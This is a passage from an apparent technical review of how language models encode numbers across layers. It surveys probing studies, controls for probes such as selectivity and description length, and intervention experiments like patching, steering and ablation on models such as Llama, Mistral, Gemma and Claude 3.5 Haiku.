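*Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, tested whether the waves persist inside the network. The team trained sinusoidal probes on the states at numbers in recipes, legal dates, diagnostic codes and word problems, after replacing the original numbers with random ones so that every number was equally likely. Across six models, most probes identified more than 90% of numbers they had not seen in training. Probes trained on these texts also worked on bare arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic worked much less well on ordinary text.

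They then trained a probe on all layers but one and tested it on the layer left out. In three models from different families, it was 95% to 100% accurate for every intermediate layer, and only the first and last layers differed substantially. If the middle layers replaced the waves with another code, the probe should fail on at least one of them. So a complete change of code at the number position is unlikely to be the cause of any drop in numerical order in the middle of these networks. A second code could still grow or fade alongside the waves, and the last layer might use a different code.

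Štefánik and colleagues also used their probes to trace wrong answers to particular layers of Llama 3.2 3B. They read the model's provisional result after each layer and noted where a correct result became incorrect. In division, layer 5 made a correct result incorrect in over 10% of cases. According to the probes, the model had reached the correct result internally in 94.4% of the divisions it got wrong. Removing layer 5, 9 or 11 reduced division errors by 27% to 64%.

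There are three reasons to be cautious about these figures. Štefánik and colleagues note that the probes found very few correct results in the lower layers in absolute terms, which limits how widely the method applies. Dividing whole numbers often gives small answers, so a search through every layer may sometimes find the right one by luck. Removing a layer also removes everything else it does, so the improvement does not prove that the layer had corrupted a number.

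### A circle that forms late

At the answer position, digit structure can appear near the end of the network. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied additions and subtractions with results from 0 to 99 in Gemma4-12B-it, a 48-layer Google model that writes numbers digit by digit. Earlier layers held only a weak signal of the result, and the accuracy of linear probes rose sharply around layer 35. To look for a digit circle, they projected the states onto the plane that best fitted a wave with a period of 10. Results with different last digits were barely separated at layer 34. A circle began to emerge at layer 35 and was clear by layer 38.

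The planes kept changing after that. Juan and colleagues measured the overlap between planes on a scale from 0, for planes at right angles, to 1, for identical planes. The planes at layers 42 to 44 overlapped most with those of the surrounding layers, which suggests that the code stabilizes there. Even in these layers, the planes for addition and subtraction aligned only weakly, and those for addition in text and in images had an average overlap of 0.008. A search for one fixed circle across tasks could therefore miss the code.

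The order in which formats appear is better evidence that the model rewrites a number as digits than the late circle alone, because no code for the result can appear until the model has computed it. In Yan's study of addition, the whole sum became readable well before its separate digits did. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the digit a model was about to write became easier to decode with depth, with nonlinear probes reaching above 90% accuracy in the final layers. When Gemma multiplied, Juan and colleagues could read the rough size of the product at layers where the exact product was still hard to identify. This sequence fits a conversion from value to digits, but a model that narrowed down the answer and then computed each digit separately could also produce it.

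The visible circle may also matter less than it seems. In Gemma, Juan and colleagues learned 22 directions at layer 43 along which swapping a state's coordinates usually swapped the model's answer. The 11 directions that best matched the waves produced only 23% of the full effect. In a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, 11 directions produced 84%.

### Can both codes coexist?

The main objection to the idea that the code changes is that models may hold magnitude and digits at the same time. Levy and Geva allow for this, since their results don't rule it out. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) provides evidence for it from Mistral-7B, a model in which Levy and Geva's digit probes were perfect in the best layer. On numbers in decimal and scientific notation, linear probes for the logarithm of the value reached an $R^2$ above 0.998. Their median error was 2.3%, which is accurate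 enough for comparing most numbers but not for writing them out. On numbers in scientific papers, the $R^2$ was only 0.51. Magnitude may even be the more prominent code. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), Cacioli estimates that magnitude explains 55–63% of the variance in distances between representations of numbers, compared with 8–15% for digit count.

Late layers can also hold more than the next digit. Juan and colleagues divided their 22 directions into 9 that the output head uses to choose among the ten digits and 13 that have no direct effect on that choice. They then combined the 9 coordinates from a run whose answer was 52 with the 13 from a run whose answer was 57. The model still wrote 5 first, but its top choice for the digit after the 5 was 7 in 77.6% of cases.

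Juan and colleagues conclude that the 13 directions store the whole number until the model needs it, but the result doesn't show that they store it as a magnitude. When the second number was 67 instead of 57, the model wrote 57 in about half the cases, combining the tens digit of 52 with the units digit of 67. Separate stores for the two digits would also produce this mix.

Replacement is hard to prove, because a number's digits determine its value. A flexible probe can compute 19 from a 1 and a 9, so its success doesn't show that a separate code for the value has survived. A better test would remove the digit directions from the states at one token position and then try to recover the value at each layer. If digits replaced the value code, the value should remain recoverable in early layers but not in late ones. Digit probes should also start near chance and improve with depth. Levy and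 Geva's results already count against this second prediction at the number position, because their probes could read the digits from about layer 3.

Edits to the model's internal state could then show which code it uses. For the question "Is 19 at least 20?", one edit would move the state for 19 along the value direction to where 20 lies, and another would change its positions on the digit circles from 1 and 9 to 2 and 0. If the digit code replaces the value code, only the first edit should change the answer in early layers, and only the second in later layers. If both edits worked in the same layer, the model would be using both codes there.

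## Can the number still be read out? Tests with probes

The three explanations for a loss of numerical order predict different results for decoding the number from a late hidden state. If the later layers lose the number, every decoder should do worse there. If they shift to predicting the next token, the number may be encoded more weakly or along a different direction, but a probe trained on a late layer should often still find it. If they rewrite the number as digits, a probe for the digits should succeed and a probe for the value should fail.

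### Information that a given decoder can use

Mutual information can't separate these cases. According to the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, the exact states of a language model identify the number at every layer, so mutual information stays the same however hard the number becomes to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on the decoder. One first chooses a family $\mathcal{V}$ of decoders, such as all linear probes, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible values of the number $X$. The usable information about $X$ in the state $S$ is then

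$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(S \to X) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f(X)\right] - \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f(X \mid S)\right]$$

The first term is the average prediction loss of the best decoder in the family without access to the state. The second is the loss of the best decoder with access, so the difference is how much the state lowers the loss. If the family contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information. If it contains only linear regressions with normally distributed errors of variance 1/2, usable information equals $R^2$ times the variance of the number. A plot of a linear probe's $R^2$ by layer therefore shows usable information up to a constant factor.

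Usable information can rise from one layer to the next, whereas the data-processing inequality prevents mutual information from rising. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. An encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. A layer can likewise make information usable to a probe. In layer D of the eight-number example, which puts the numbers on a circle, a linear probe has an $R^2$ of 0.65, so the usable information is 0.65 × 5.25, or about 3.4. If the next layer unrolled the circle into a line, this would rise to 5.25, even though each state in layer D already identified its number. A layer that wound a line into a circle would make a linear probe less accurate without losing any information.

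The result always depends on the family of probes used. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) treats this family as a hypothesis about the form in which a network encodes a property. Linear probes are a natural choice for numbers because attention also reads states through linear maps. But an MLP block can compute nonlinear functions, so the next layer may still be able to use a number that no linear probe can read.

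### A test in five steps

A test that tells the explanations apart needs several probes, and it should treat the number position and the answer position separately.

1. At every layer, train a new linear probe for the number or its logarithm.
2. Take the linear probe from a middle layer and apply it to the late layers without retraining.
3. At every layer, also train a circular probe for each digit and a nonlinear probe, such as a small MLP.
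4. Score each probe only on numbers and sentences that did not occur in its training data.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with the numbers' labels shuffled.

The pattern of successes and failures in the late layers then points to one of four readings.

| New linear probe | Middle-layer probe, not retrained | Circular or nonlinear probe | What the pattern points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | usually works | The number is still in the same direction, and something else dominates the order score |
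| works | fails | usually works | The number has moved to another direction |
| fails | fails | works | The code has changed |
| fails | fails | fails | Loss, at least for these kinds of decoder |

The second step needs care because $R^2$ penalises a change of scale as well as a change of direction. In layer A of the eight-number example, a linear probe reads the number from the first coordinate. In layer B, that coordinate is $0.3x$, so the same probe predicts 2.1 for 7 and its $R^2$ drops to −0.63. Its predictions are still in the right order, though, and multiplying them by a constant would make them exact. A transferred probe should therefore be scored by correlation too, so that a number encoded at a smaller scale is not mistaken for one encoded in a different direction.

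The tests in which sinusoidal probes transferred between middle layers, but not to the first or last, were a version of the second step. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, suggest why transfer failed at those two layers. The weights of probes trained separately at each layer indicate that a few features contained all the information about the number in the middle layers, but that it was spread over most of the features in the first and last layers. Most of the newly trained probes with an accuracy below 80% were also at those two layers. A drop at the last layer may therefore reflect a change of format, although the lower accuracy means that some information may also have been lost.

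The third step can change the conclusion. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* compared four probes on the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B as it added three-digit numbers. Each probe tried to predict the first digit of the model's answer from the state at the equals sign. Linear regression, which has to output the digit as a value along one axis, did poorly at every layer. Logistic regression, which computes a separate linear score for each digit and picks the highest, reached about 92% accuracy in the last four or five layers, as did a circular probe and an MLP.

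Digits arranged on a circle would produce this result, because a probe that scores each digit separately can identify them but a probe that fits a single axis can't. Someone who used only linear regression might have concluded that the digit was missing. However, the study does not show that a code for digits replaced a code for the value. Linear regression also did poorly in the early layers, and it was trained to predict a single digit, not the whole sum.

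### How a probe can succeed for the wrong reason

Suppose a study uses 26 numbers and states with 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe has 4,096 weights and a constant, so it can fit any 26 labels exactly, even random ones, unless the states happen to be affinely dependent. Even with the states reduced to ten principal components, random labels would give an expected $R^2$ of 10/25, or 0.4, on the training data.

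Adding more sentences doesn't solve the problem either. If each of the 26 numbers occurs in 100 sentences, there are 2,600 states but still only 26 labels. A random split puts every number in both the training data and the test data, so the probe can memorise where each number lies and succeed even if the states have no numerical order. The fourth step therefore holds out whole numbers. It also holds out whole sentences, because the other words in a sentence can reveal the number, as in "The number after two is three".

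A probe can also compute something that the model has not computed, such as a number's value from its digits. Even a linear probe can do this if the model represents each digit along its own direction. For 5678, the probe would multiply the digits by 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 and add the results. A nonlinear probe might add two numbers that the model has not yet added.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* tested whether probes can do the addition themselves. At layer 5, MLP probes could read the individual digits of the two input numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes could add, they should also have predicted the first digit of the sum there, but they did so accurately only in much deeper layers. The paper infers that the late probes relied on partial information about the result that the model itself had computed. But each probe had only 560 sums to learn from and might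 have learned to add with more training data.

A third problem is that a probe can reach an $R^2$ of about 0.99 from number length alone. When lengths from two to nine digits are equally common and the numbers of each length are evenly spread, length alone gives 0.988. A probe that scores 0.998 on such numbers still reads much more than length from the state, because it leaves only about a sixth as much error.

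### Control tasks and description length

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task with arbitrary answers to find out how much a probe learns on its own. The main task was to identify a word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the main task minus accuracy on the control task.

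They tested the probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model without a transformer. A linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more flexible probe was hardly better at grammar but much better at memorising. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 increased selectivity. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs and units during training, did not reliably increase it.

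Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. On real tags, the linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% in ELMo's first layer and 96.6% in its second, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 points to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be slightly more accurate in the first layer because the word's identity is easier to access there. A slight decline in a number probe's accuracy could have a similar cause.

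For numbers, the equivalent control assigns each number a random value that stays the same in every sentence. If the probe is tested on numbers that were not in its training data, it should do no better than chance, because training provides no information about their random values. A higher score would indicate a flaw in the procedure. If the probe is instead tested on numbers from its training data in new sentences, a high score means that it can tell the numbers apart. In a late layer without numerical order, such a score would be direct evidence against information loss.

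The same ambiguity complicates selectivity as a measure of probe quality. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the representation cannot help a probe predict random labels. The paper's own probe reached 74% accuracy on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test suggested the opposite. A probe can score well on random labels because it is flexible, because the states clearly identify each word, or both.

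Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on all the labels so far, and the sender uses it to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $q$ costs $-\log_2 q$ bits. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at examples $t_1, \dots, t_S$, the total is

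$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i\left(\text{labels } t_i + 1 \text{ to } t_{i+1} \mid \text{their states}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. Suppose there are 1,000 states, each labelled with one of eight numbers. Sending the labels without a probe takes 3,000 bits. If a probe learns the pattern perfectly from the first 100 labels, the total is about 300 bits, because the rest cost almost nothing. If it has to memorise many separate cases, the total is much higher, even if the final probe is just as accurate.

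In ELMo's input layer, a standard probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Description length ranked the two tasks more sensibly, at 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. In the next layer, the lengths were 515 and 96 kilobits. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison for the input layer with ten probe designs. Accuracy ranked the tasks wrongly for eight of them, while description length ranked them correctly for all ten. For numbers, description length could reveal a decline that accuracy hides. If probes are equally accurate in an early and a late layer but need many more bits in the late one, the number has become harder to extract.

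### Later safeguards

Researchers still use control tasks, and the 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends selectivity as a check on high probe accuracy. Several later methods address problems that random labels alone do not.

One is conditional probing, from Hewitt and colleagues, which measures what a state adds to a baseline $B$. It trains one probe on the baseline and the state together and another on the baseline alone:

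$$\text{score}(B, h_l) - \text{score}(B)$$

One study tested RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT. With an ordinary probe, information about parts of speech became harder to read in the later layers. When the study used each word's initial embedding as a baseline, the information that context had added stayed readable much deeper into the network, so the decline affected only what the embedding already contained.

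This may matter a great deal for numerical order. When a whole number is one token, its embedding already determines its value, so the value is the kind of information that faded in RoBERTa. But if a model reads 5678 digit by digit, the embedding at the last position contains only the 8. A conditional probe there would measure how much information attention had brought in about the earlier digits and whether later layers kept it.

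Other controls shuffle the labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state would succeed. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, so that only position could still help predict them. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control.

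Shuffling within each length would do the same for numbers. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probed models for geographical knowledge, provides a suitable score for regression:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real labels}}{\text{error on the shuffled labels}}$$

A probe that detects only the length of numbers with two to nine digits has a mean squared error of about 0.065 on base-10 logarithms. If the researcher shuffles all the labels, the control probe's error is about 5.3, so the error reduction is 0.99. If the researcher shuffles only within each length, the control probe can still use length, so its error is also about 0.065 and the error reduction is 0.

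*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard methods found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon. Similarly, the paper found that a simple probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews to some extent from a BERT model with random weights. Random layers can pass on plenty of information about their input. If a number probe does as well on such a network as on a trained one, its success shows that the number is recoverable but is not evidence of what the model has learned.

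### Models that can rank numbers but not say which is larger

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* compared what probes could read with what models answered. It asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", where only one number is in scientific notation. The study made 11,200 pairs from numbers with two to nine digits and set aside 1,600 of them for testing.

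The first set of probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number from the state at its last token. In Mistral-7B, a probe on a layer near the top of the network reached an $R^2$ above 0.998 on a mixture of both notations, which was more than length alone would explain. At least in these prompts, then, the size of a number could be read very accurately from a late layer at the number position.

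The probe was much less accurate outside its training conditions. One trained only on ordinary decimals had an $R^2$ of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an $R^2$ of 0.34 on decimals. On numbers from arXiv papers, even a probe trained on such text reached only 0.51, with a median error of 19%. The study suggests that numbers in papers have many roles, which a model may represent in different subspaces. Having only 4,000 training examples for states with 4,096 dimensions may also have lowered the score.

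The second set of probes used the last token of the question to predict which number was larger. The table compares their accuracy with that of the models' own answers, before and after further training.

| Model | Model's answers | Ranking probe | Answers after fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
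| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

The probes were right more than 90% of the time, while the models' answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who judged by the answers alone might have concluded that the models did not encode how large the numbers were. But the comparison favours the probes, which learned from 8,000 labelled pairs, while the models were given only one worked example. Llama-2-7B copied the position of the correct answer in that example. When the researchers swapped the example's two numbers, it switched from always choosing the second number to always choosing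 the first. All the models improved with more examples.

The ranking probes may also have done part of the comparison themselves. If the last state contains the logarithms of both numbers, a linear probe can subtract one from the other and check the sign. There is some evidence that the models did the comparison. When the study compared the sizes that the first set of probes had read from the two numbers, accuracy fell to chance for numbers within about 15% of each other. The ranking probes were much more accurate on such close numbers in four of the seven models. But the two methods read states at different tokens, so the ranking probes may have done better because the last token's state contained more precise sizes.

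Across the seven models, average probe performance in the first three layers correlated strongly with answer accuracy, although these early probes were still fairly poor. The study's tentative explanation is that early information is more useful because more of the network remains to process it. A size that becomes readable only near the last layers may come too late to help. However, seven models are a small sample, and a model that is better overall could have both better early probes and better answers.

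To test for a causal link, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the comparison task with a combined training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + 0.02\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}$$

The second term is the loss of a ranking probe attached about 90% of the way through the network, which pushes the model to make the comparison easier to read at that layer. Ordinary fine-tuning raised average answer accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, and adding the probe's loss raised it another 3.22 points, to 94.8%. That further gain was uneven, with one of the DeepSeek models improving by 11 points and Llama-3.1 getting slightly worse. Without that DeepSeek model, the average gain would have been 1.9 points.

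The result suggests that making the comparison more readable can help a model answer, but not that the original models used the information the probes had found. The extra loss changed both the states and the layers that process them. The researchers acknowledge that they never edited the states while a model was answering, so their probes show what the states represent but not whether the model uses it. Ordinary fine-tuning closed most of the gap, which fits the view that the models already had much of the information they needed but had not learned to use it in this task.

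*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) found a similar separation for a different question, whether a mathematical problem has a solution. Linear probes could predict both the correct answer and the answer the model would give, and the paper reports that the two probes used distinct directions. A late layer can therefore contain the correct answer along one direction while another direction predicts the wrong answer the model is about to give.

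### Why a failed probe proves less

If a linear probe recovers numbers that were absent from its training data, and the controls rule out length and context as explanations, then the state contains the number in a form that a linear decoder can read. The information is therefore not lost to linear decoders or to any broader class of decoders that includes them. This result doesn't rule out a loss of precision, because a probe with a typical error of 2.3% can't show that the state still distinguishes 5678 from 5679.

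A probe can fail for reasons other than lost information, the simplest being a poor match between the probe and how the model encodes the number. Štefánik and colleagues tried to recover the earlier parts of long numbers from the state at the last token in Llama 3.2 1B. They used a sinusoidal probe and the tuned lens, a trained version of the logit lens. The tuned lens recovered number tokens at most two steps back, and then with only 50% accuracy. The sinusoidal probe identified the immediately preceding part of the number with 99% accuracy and could recover parts further back. But its accuracy fell close to zero for the fifth preceding token, which could mean the state had lost that part or the probe no longer matched the encoding.

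Too little data can also make a probe fail. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated reliably from samples, but for linear probes their bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes four times as much data. Noise from the context makes this worse in late layers, where the number being probed for may account for a small share of the variance.

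If a probe fails to read the number from the late states, researchers can test its sensitivity by adding an artificial number signal to those states and weakening it until the probe misses it. If the probe detects even a very faint artificial signal but not the model's own, the model has no comparably strong signal in that format. This is good evidence that the number is lost to that kind of decoder, but the number could still be present in another format or as a weaker signal.

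## Does the model still use the number? Tests by intervention

A probe can read a number that the model doesn't use, so even a perfect probe can't show whether a late hidden state still affects the answer. To test this, researchers change the state while the model runs and check whether the output changes. Their conclusions depend on which part of the state they change, at which layer and token, and how they score the result.

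### Three kinds of edit

Activation patching can replace a whole hidden state with one from another run, which carries over everything that differs between the two runs. A narrower patch carries over only the difference along one direction. If $h$ is the current state, $h'$ the state from the other run and $u$ a direction of length 1, the new state is

$$h + \big(u \cdot (h' - h)\big)\,u$$

Steering adds a fixed amount of a direction and needs no second run:

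$$h + \alpha u$$

The direction often comes from the weights of a linear probe, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. Ablation removes whatever the state contains along a direction, or along several directions at once:

$$h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

Patching and steering test sufficiency, meaning whether changing a part of the state is enough to change the output. Ablation tests necessity, meaning whether the model still works without that part. A part can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose that a model stores a copy of a number in each of two coordinates, and that a later unit outputs yes if the larger of the two is at least 4. If the number is 6, setting one coordinate to 0 changes nothing, because the other still holds 6. If the number is 3, setting the same coordinate to 6 changes the output from no to yes. The coordinate is sufficient to change the output but not necessary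 for it, even though the unit uses it every time.

In real networks, later layers also sometimes compensate when an earlier one fails, which some researchers call the hydra effect. Ablation can then look harmless even though the model normally relies on what the researcher removed. Ablation can also hurt performance when the model doesn't rely on what the researcher removed, because it can produce states unlike any that normally occur in the network. Careful studies therefore also remove random directions for comparison.

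### Where addition takes in its numbers

Zhu and colleagues used probes, patching and steering to study addition. In LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the probes at a number's last digit were most precise in the middle layers. At layer 0, their predictions mostly followed the number's length. At layer 10 they were close to the true values, and at layer 30 they were noisy again. Small nonlinear probes generally did no better than linear ones. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the model first estimates a number from its length and then refines the estimate, in a process that "may not be lossless".

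Their patching experiments on Mistral-7B, with states from a run in which the first number was 9999, show which of these states the answer depends on. If $o$ is the original answer, $o'$ the answer with 9999 and $o^*$ the answer after the patch, the effect of the patch is

$$E = \frac{|o^* - o|}{|o' - o|}$$

For 5678 plus 1234, $o$ is 6912 and $o'$ is 11233. Patching the state at the 5 gave 10912, an effect of 0.93, while patching the state at the 8 had an effect of only 0.0002. The measure therefore mostly reflects the first digit, and Zhu and colleagues intend it only as a qualitative guide.

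Before layer 14, patching the digits changed the answer a great deal, while patching the last token of the prompt changed it very little. After layer 20, the effects were reversed. Between these layers, the model moves the information it needs from the number positions to the answer position. This fits the brief transfer that Mamidanna and colleagues found in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B.

The late rise in probe error coincides with this handover. The probes at the number's last digit become noisy in layers where that position no longer affects the answer, because later tokens read it only in earlier layers. Whatever the state has lost by layer 30 therefore can't have made the sum wrong. Zhu and colleagues warn that losses in the encoding will cause errors in later computation, but this can apply only to losses before the handover. The match in timing is approximate, because the detailed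 probe-error results and the patching results again come from different models.

Probes also read the input numbers less accurately at the last token of the prompt than at other positions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model stops storing the inputs at the last token once it has computed the sum.

The state patched in at the 8 came from the last digit of 9999, and according to the probes, a state in that position encodes the value of all the digits so far. If the addition had used that value, the answer should have moved towards 11233. Instead it rose by 1, as if only the units digit had changed. In this sum, the model seems to have used a digit from the state but not the value that a probe could read there.

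### Pushing the answer upwards

Zhu and colleagues took their steering direction from probes that predict the model's answer at the last token of the prompt. They added it with $\alpha = 2$ in six consecutive layers, for every token the model generated, and counted a success whenever the answer became larger. Steering layers 14 to 19 succeeded on 73% of 1,000 questions, far more often than a control that pushed each state along its own direction. Steering toward smaller answers worked best in about the same layers. When they steered only five layers, the highest success rate was 69.8%, perhaps because the remaining layers undo part of the edit.

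This standard of success is easy to meet, because an edit that changed every answer at random would make about half of them larger. In one example, steering changed the sum of 2936 and 3519 from 6455 to 12515, which is larger but wasn't a chosen target. When Zhu and colleagues calculated the edit that should move the encoded answer to a particular value, the model still gave its original answer. The direction influences the size of the answer in the middle layers, but these edits can't set the answer precisely.

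Steering layers 25 to 30 left the answer at 6455. The handover can't explain this failure, because the output head reads the last token directly, and patching the whole state there in late layers does change the answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the late state still contains the value but the model computes its answer from a different part of the state. This is expected if the answer position has converted the sum into digits.

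A simpler possible explanation is the size of the push, which was the same in every layer, whereas hidden states usually get longer with depth. A push that barely affects a long state near the end of the network could overwhelm a short one near the beginning, and steering layers 0 to 5 did produce nonsense. Repeating the experiment with pushes proportional to the state's length would help decide between the two explanations.

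### Orderly late states with little effect

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, a preprint by independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli, shows the sharpest contrast between representing numerical order and using it. The main models were versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five different sentences, averaged each number's states over the sentences and measured the distances between the averages. Cacioli then used RSA to compare these distances with two predictions, the plain difference $|a - b|$ and the logarithmic difference $|\log a - \log b|$, and repeated the procedure for durations and physical distances.

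The analysis covered the 16 layers in the second half of each network. In these layers, the correlation with the logarithmic prediction ranged from .68 to .96 across both models and all three kinds of quantity. For numbers in Llama's best layers it was .93 to .96, compared with .51 to .69 for plain differences. The states therefore had a strong logarithmic order in the half of the network where other studies report a decline, although averaging over sentences removes much of the context that could disturb that order.

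To test whether the models use this order, Cacioli trained a linear probe to predict the logarithm of the number, then shifted the models' states along the probe's direction by four different amounts. Cacioli measured how much these shifts changed the model's probability of choosing an answer when it compared two quantities, using ten random directions as controls. A first test with plain numerals showed no convincing effect, but both models were right at least 97.6% of the time, which left little room for a shift to change anything. A follow-up used harder comparisons, such as "three dozen" with "twenty-eight", on which Llama was right 78.6% of the time and Mistral 74.4%.

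The table gives the results of the follow-up. Specificity is the average effect of the number direction divided by that of the random directions. The later layer in each model is the one whose states best matched the logarithmic prediction.

| Model and layer | Average change in probability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.011 or 0.001 | 1.22 |
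| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.29 |

At layer 5 of Llama, shifting along the number direction had about four times the effect of shifting along a random one, and the effect changed steadily with the size of the shift. At layer 23, the effect was hardly larger than that of a random direction.

The preprint gives two figures for the effect of the number direction at layer 23, 0.001 in its table and 0.011 in its text. Both places give a specificity of 1.22, which is the ratio of this effect to that of random directions. The text's figure matches that ratio, since the text reports an effect of 0.009 for random directions. The table's figure would require an effect of about 0.0008 for random directions, which the preprint doesn't report. The text is therefore better supported, although its 0.011 could be a copying error, because the table has the same value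 for Mistral's layer 13. It is still uncertain whether the effect at layer 5 was about 2.5 times as large as at layer 23, as the text implies, or 28 times, as the table implies.

Even the largest effect was small, at 2.8 percentage points. The probe is also degenerate, as Cacioli acknowledges. It has only 26 averages to fit, so it fits them perfectly at every layer, and many other directions would too. The main axis correlated with the logarithm above .80, which makes the chosen direction plausible but doesn't rule out the others. The test also covers only one straight direction per layer, so it would miss nonlinear use or use spread over several directions. In Mistral, the contrast between the layers is much weaker, at 2.85 against 2.29.

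Another doubt is that the direction came from numerals, while the harder comparisons included quantities written in words. The direction might apply to both formats at layer 5 but only to numerals at layer 23. Cacioli didn't run a planned test of number words.

Cacioli interprets the contrast as a change of function, in which early layers hold magnitude in a form that the comparison uses and late layers arrange it for predicting the next token. If the edits were at the quantities' own tokens, the handover would be enough to explain the result. By layer 23, patches at number tokens had already stopped working in addition tasks, as had Haim and McNamee's edits to months and number words, so an edit at that layer would have little effect however the model stored the number. The preprint cites Zhu and colleagues' failed late steering as further evidence of a change of function, but they edited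 the answer position, so the two failures may have different causes.

### Curves that attention can compare

An edit along a straight line can also fail because the model uses a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must track how many characters the current line contains, although this number appears nowhere in the text.

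After layer 1, a linear probe predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the average states for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated this six-dimensional subspace in one early layer, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks, with little effect on other tokens.

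They then changed the count instead of removing it. Using the method Haim and McNamee applied to months, they subtracted the average state for the line's original count, 42 characters, and added the average state for a new count. This moves the count along the curve to another value. In a line where the next word was "aluminum", the substitution changed whether the model predicted a line break, and it still worked when they restricted it to the six dimensions. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that the model uses the count, because they test both necessity and sufficiency and measure the model's own predictions.

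The curve helps the model compare the character count with the line width. Attention compares two vectors through their dot product. If both quantities lay on a line, a count of 40 and a width of 50 would give 2,000, while a count of 90 and a width of 100 would give 9,000, although 10 characters remain in both cases. On a circle, the dot product can depend on the difference alone. With a count $c$ at the angle $2\pi c/T$, a width $w$ at the angle $2\pi w/T$ and a rotation that corresponds to $\varepsilon$ characters, it is

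$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\,(w - c - \varepsilon)}{T}\right)$$

If $T$ is larger than the range of possible differences, the result is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, however long the line is. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this with the real, more complicated curve. Several heads use different offsets, and their combined outputs give a precise estimate of the remaining space.

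About 90% of the way through the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in two subspaces at right angles to each other. For values from 1 to 15, each traces a moderately curved path. A flat boundary through this space predicts line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Quantities can therefore still be arranged in order very late in a network. These two quantities determine whether the next token is a line break, so the result is also consistent with the prediction account.

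### A straight direction inside a curve

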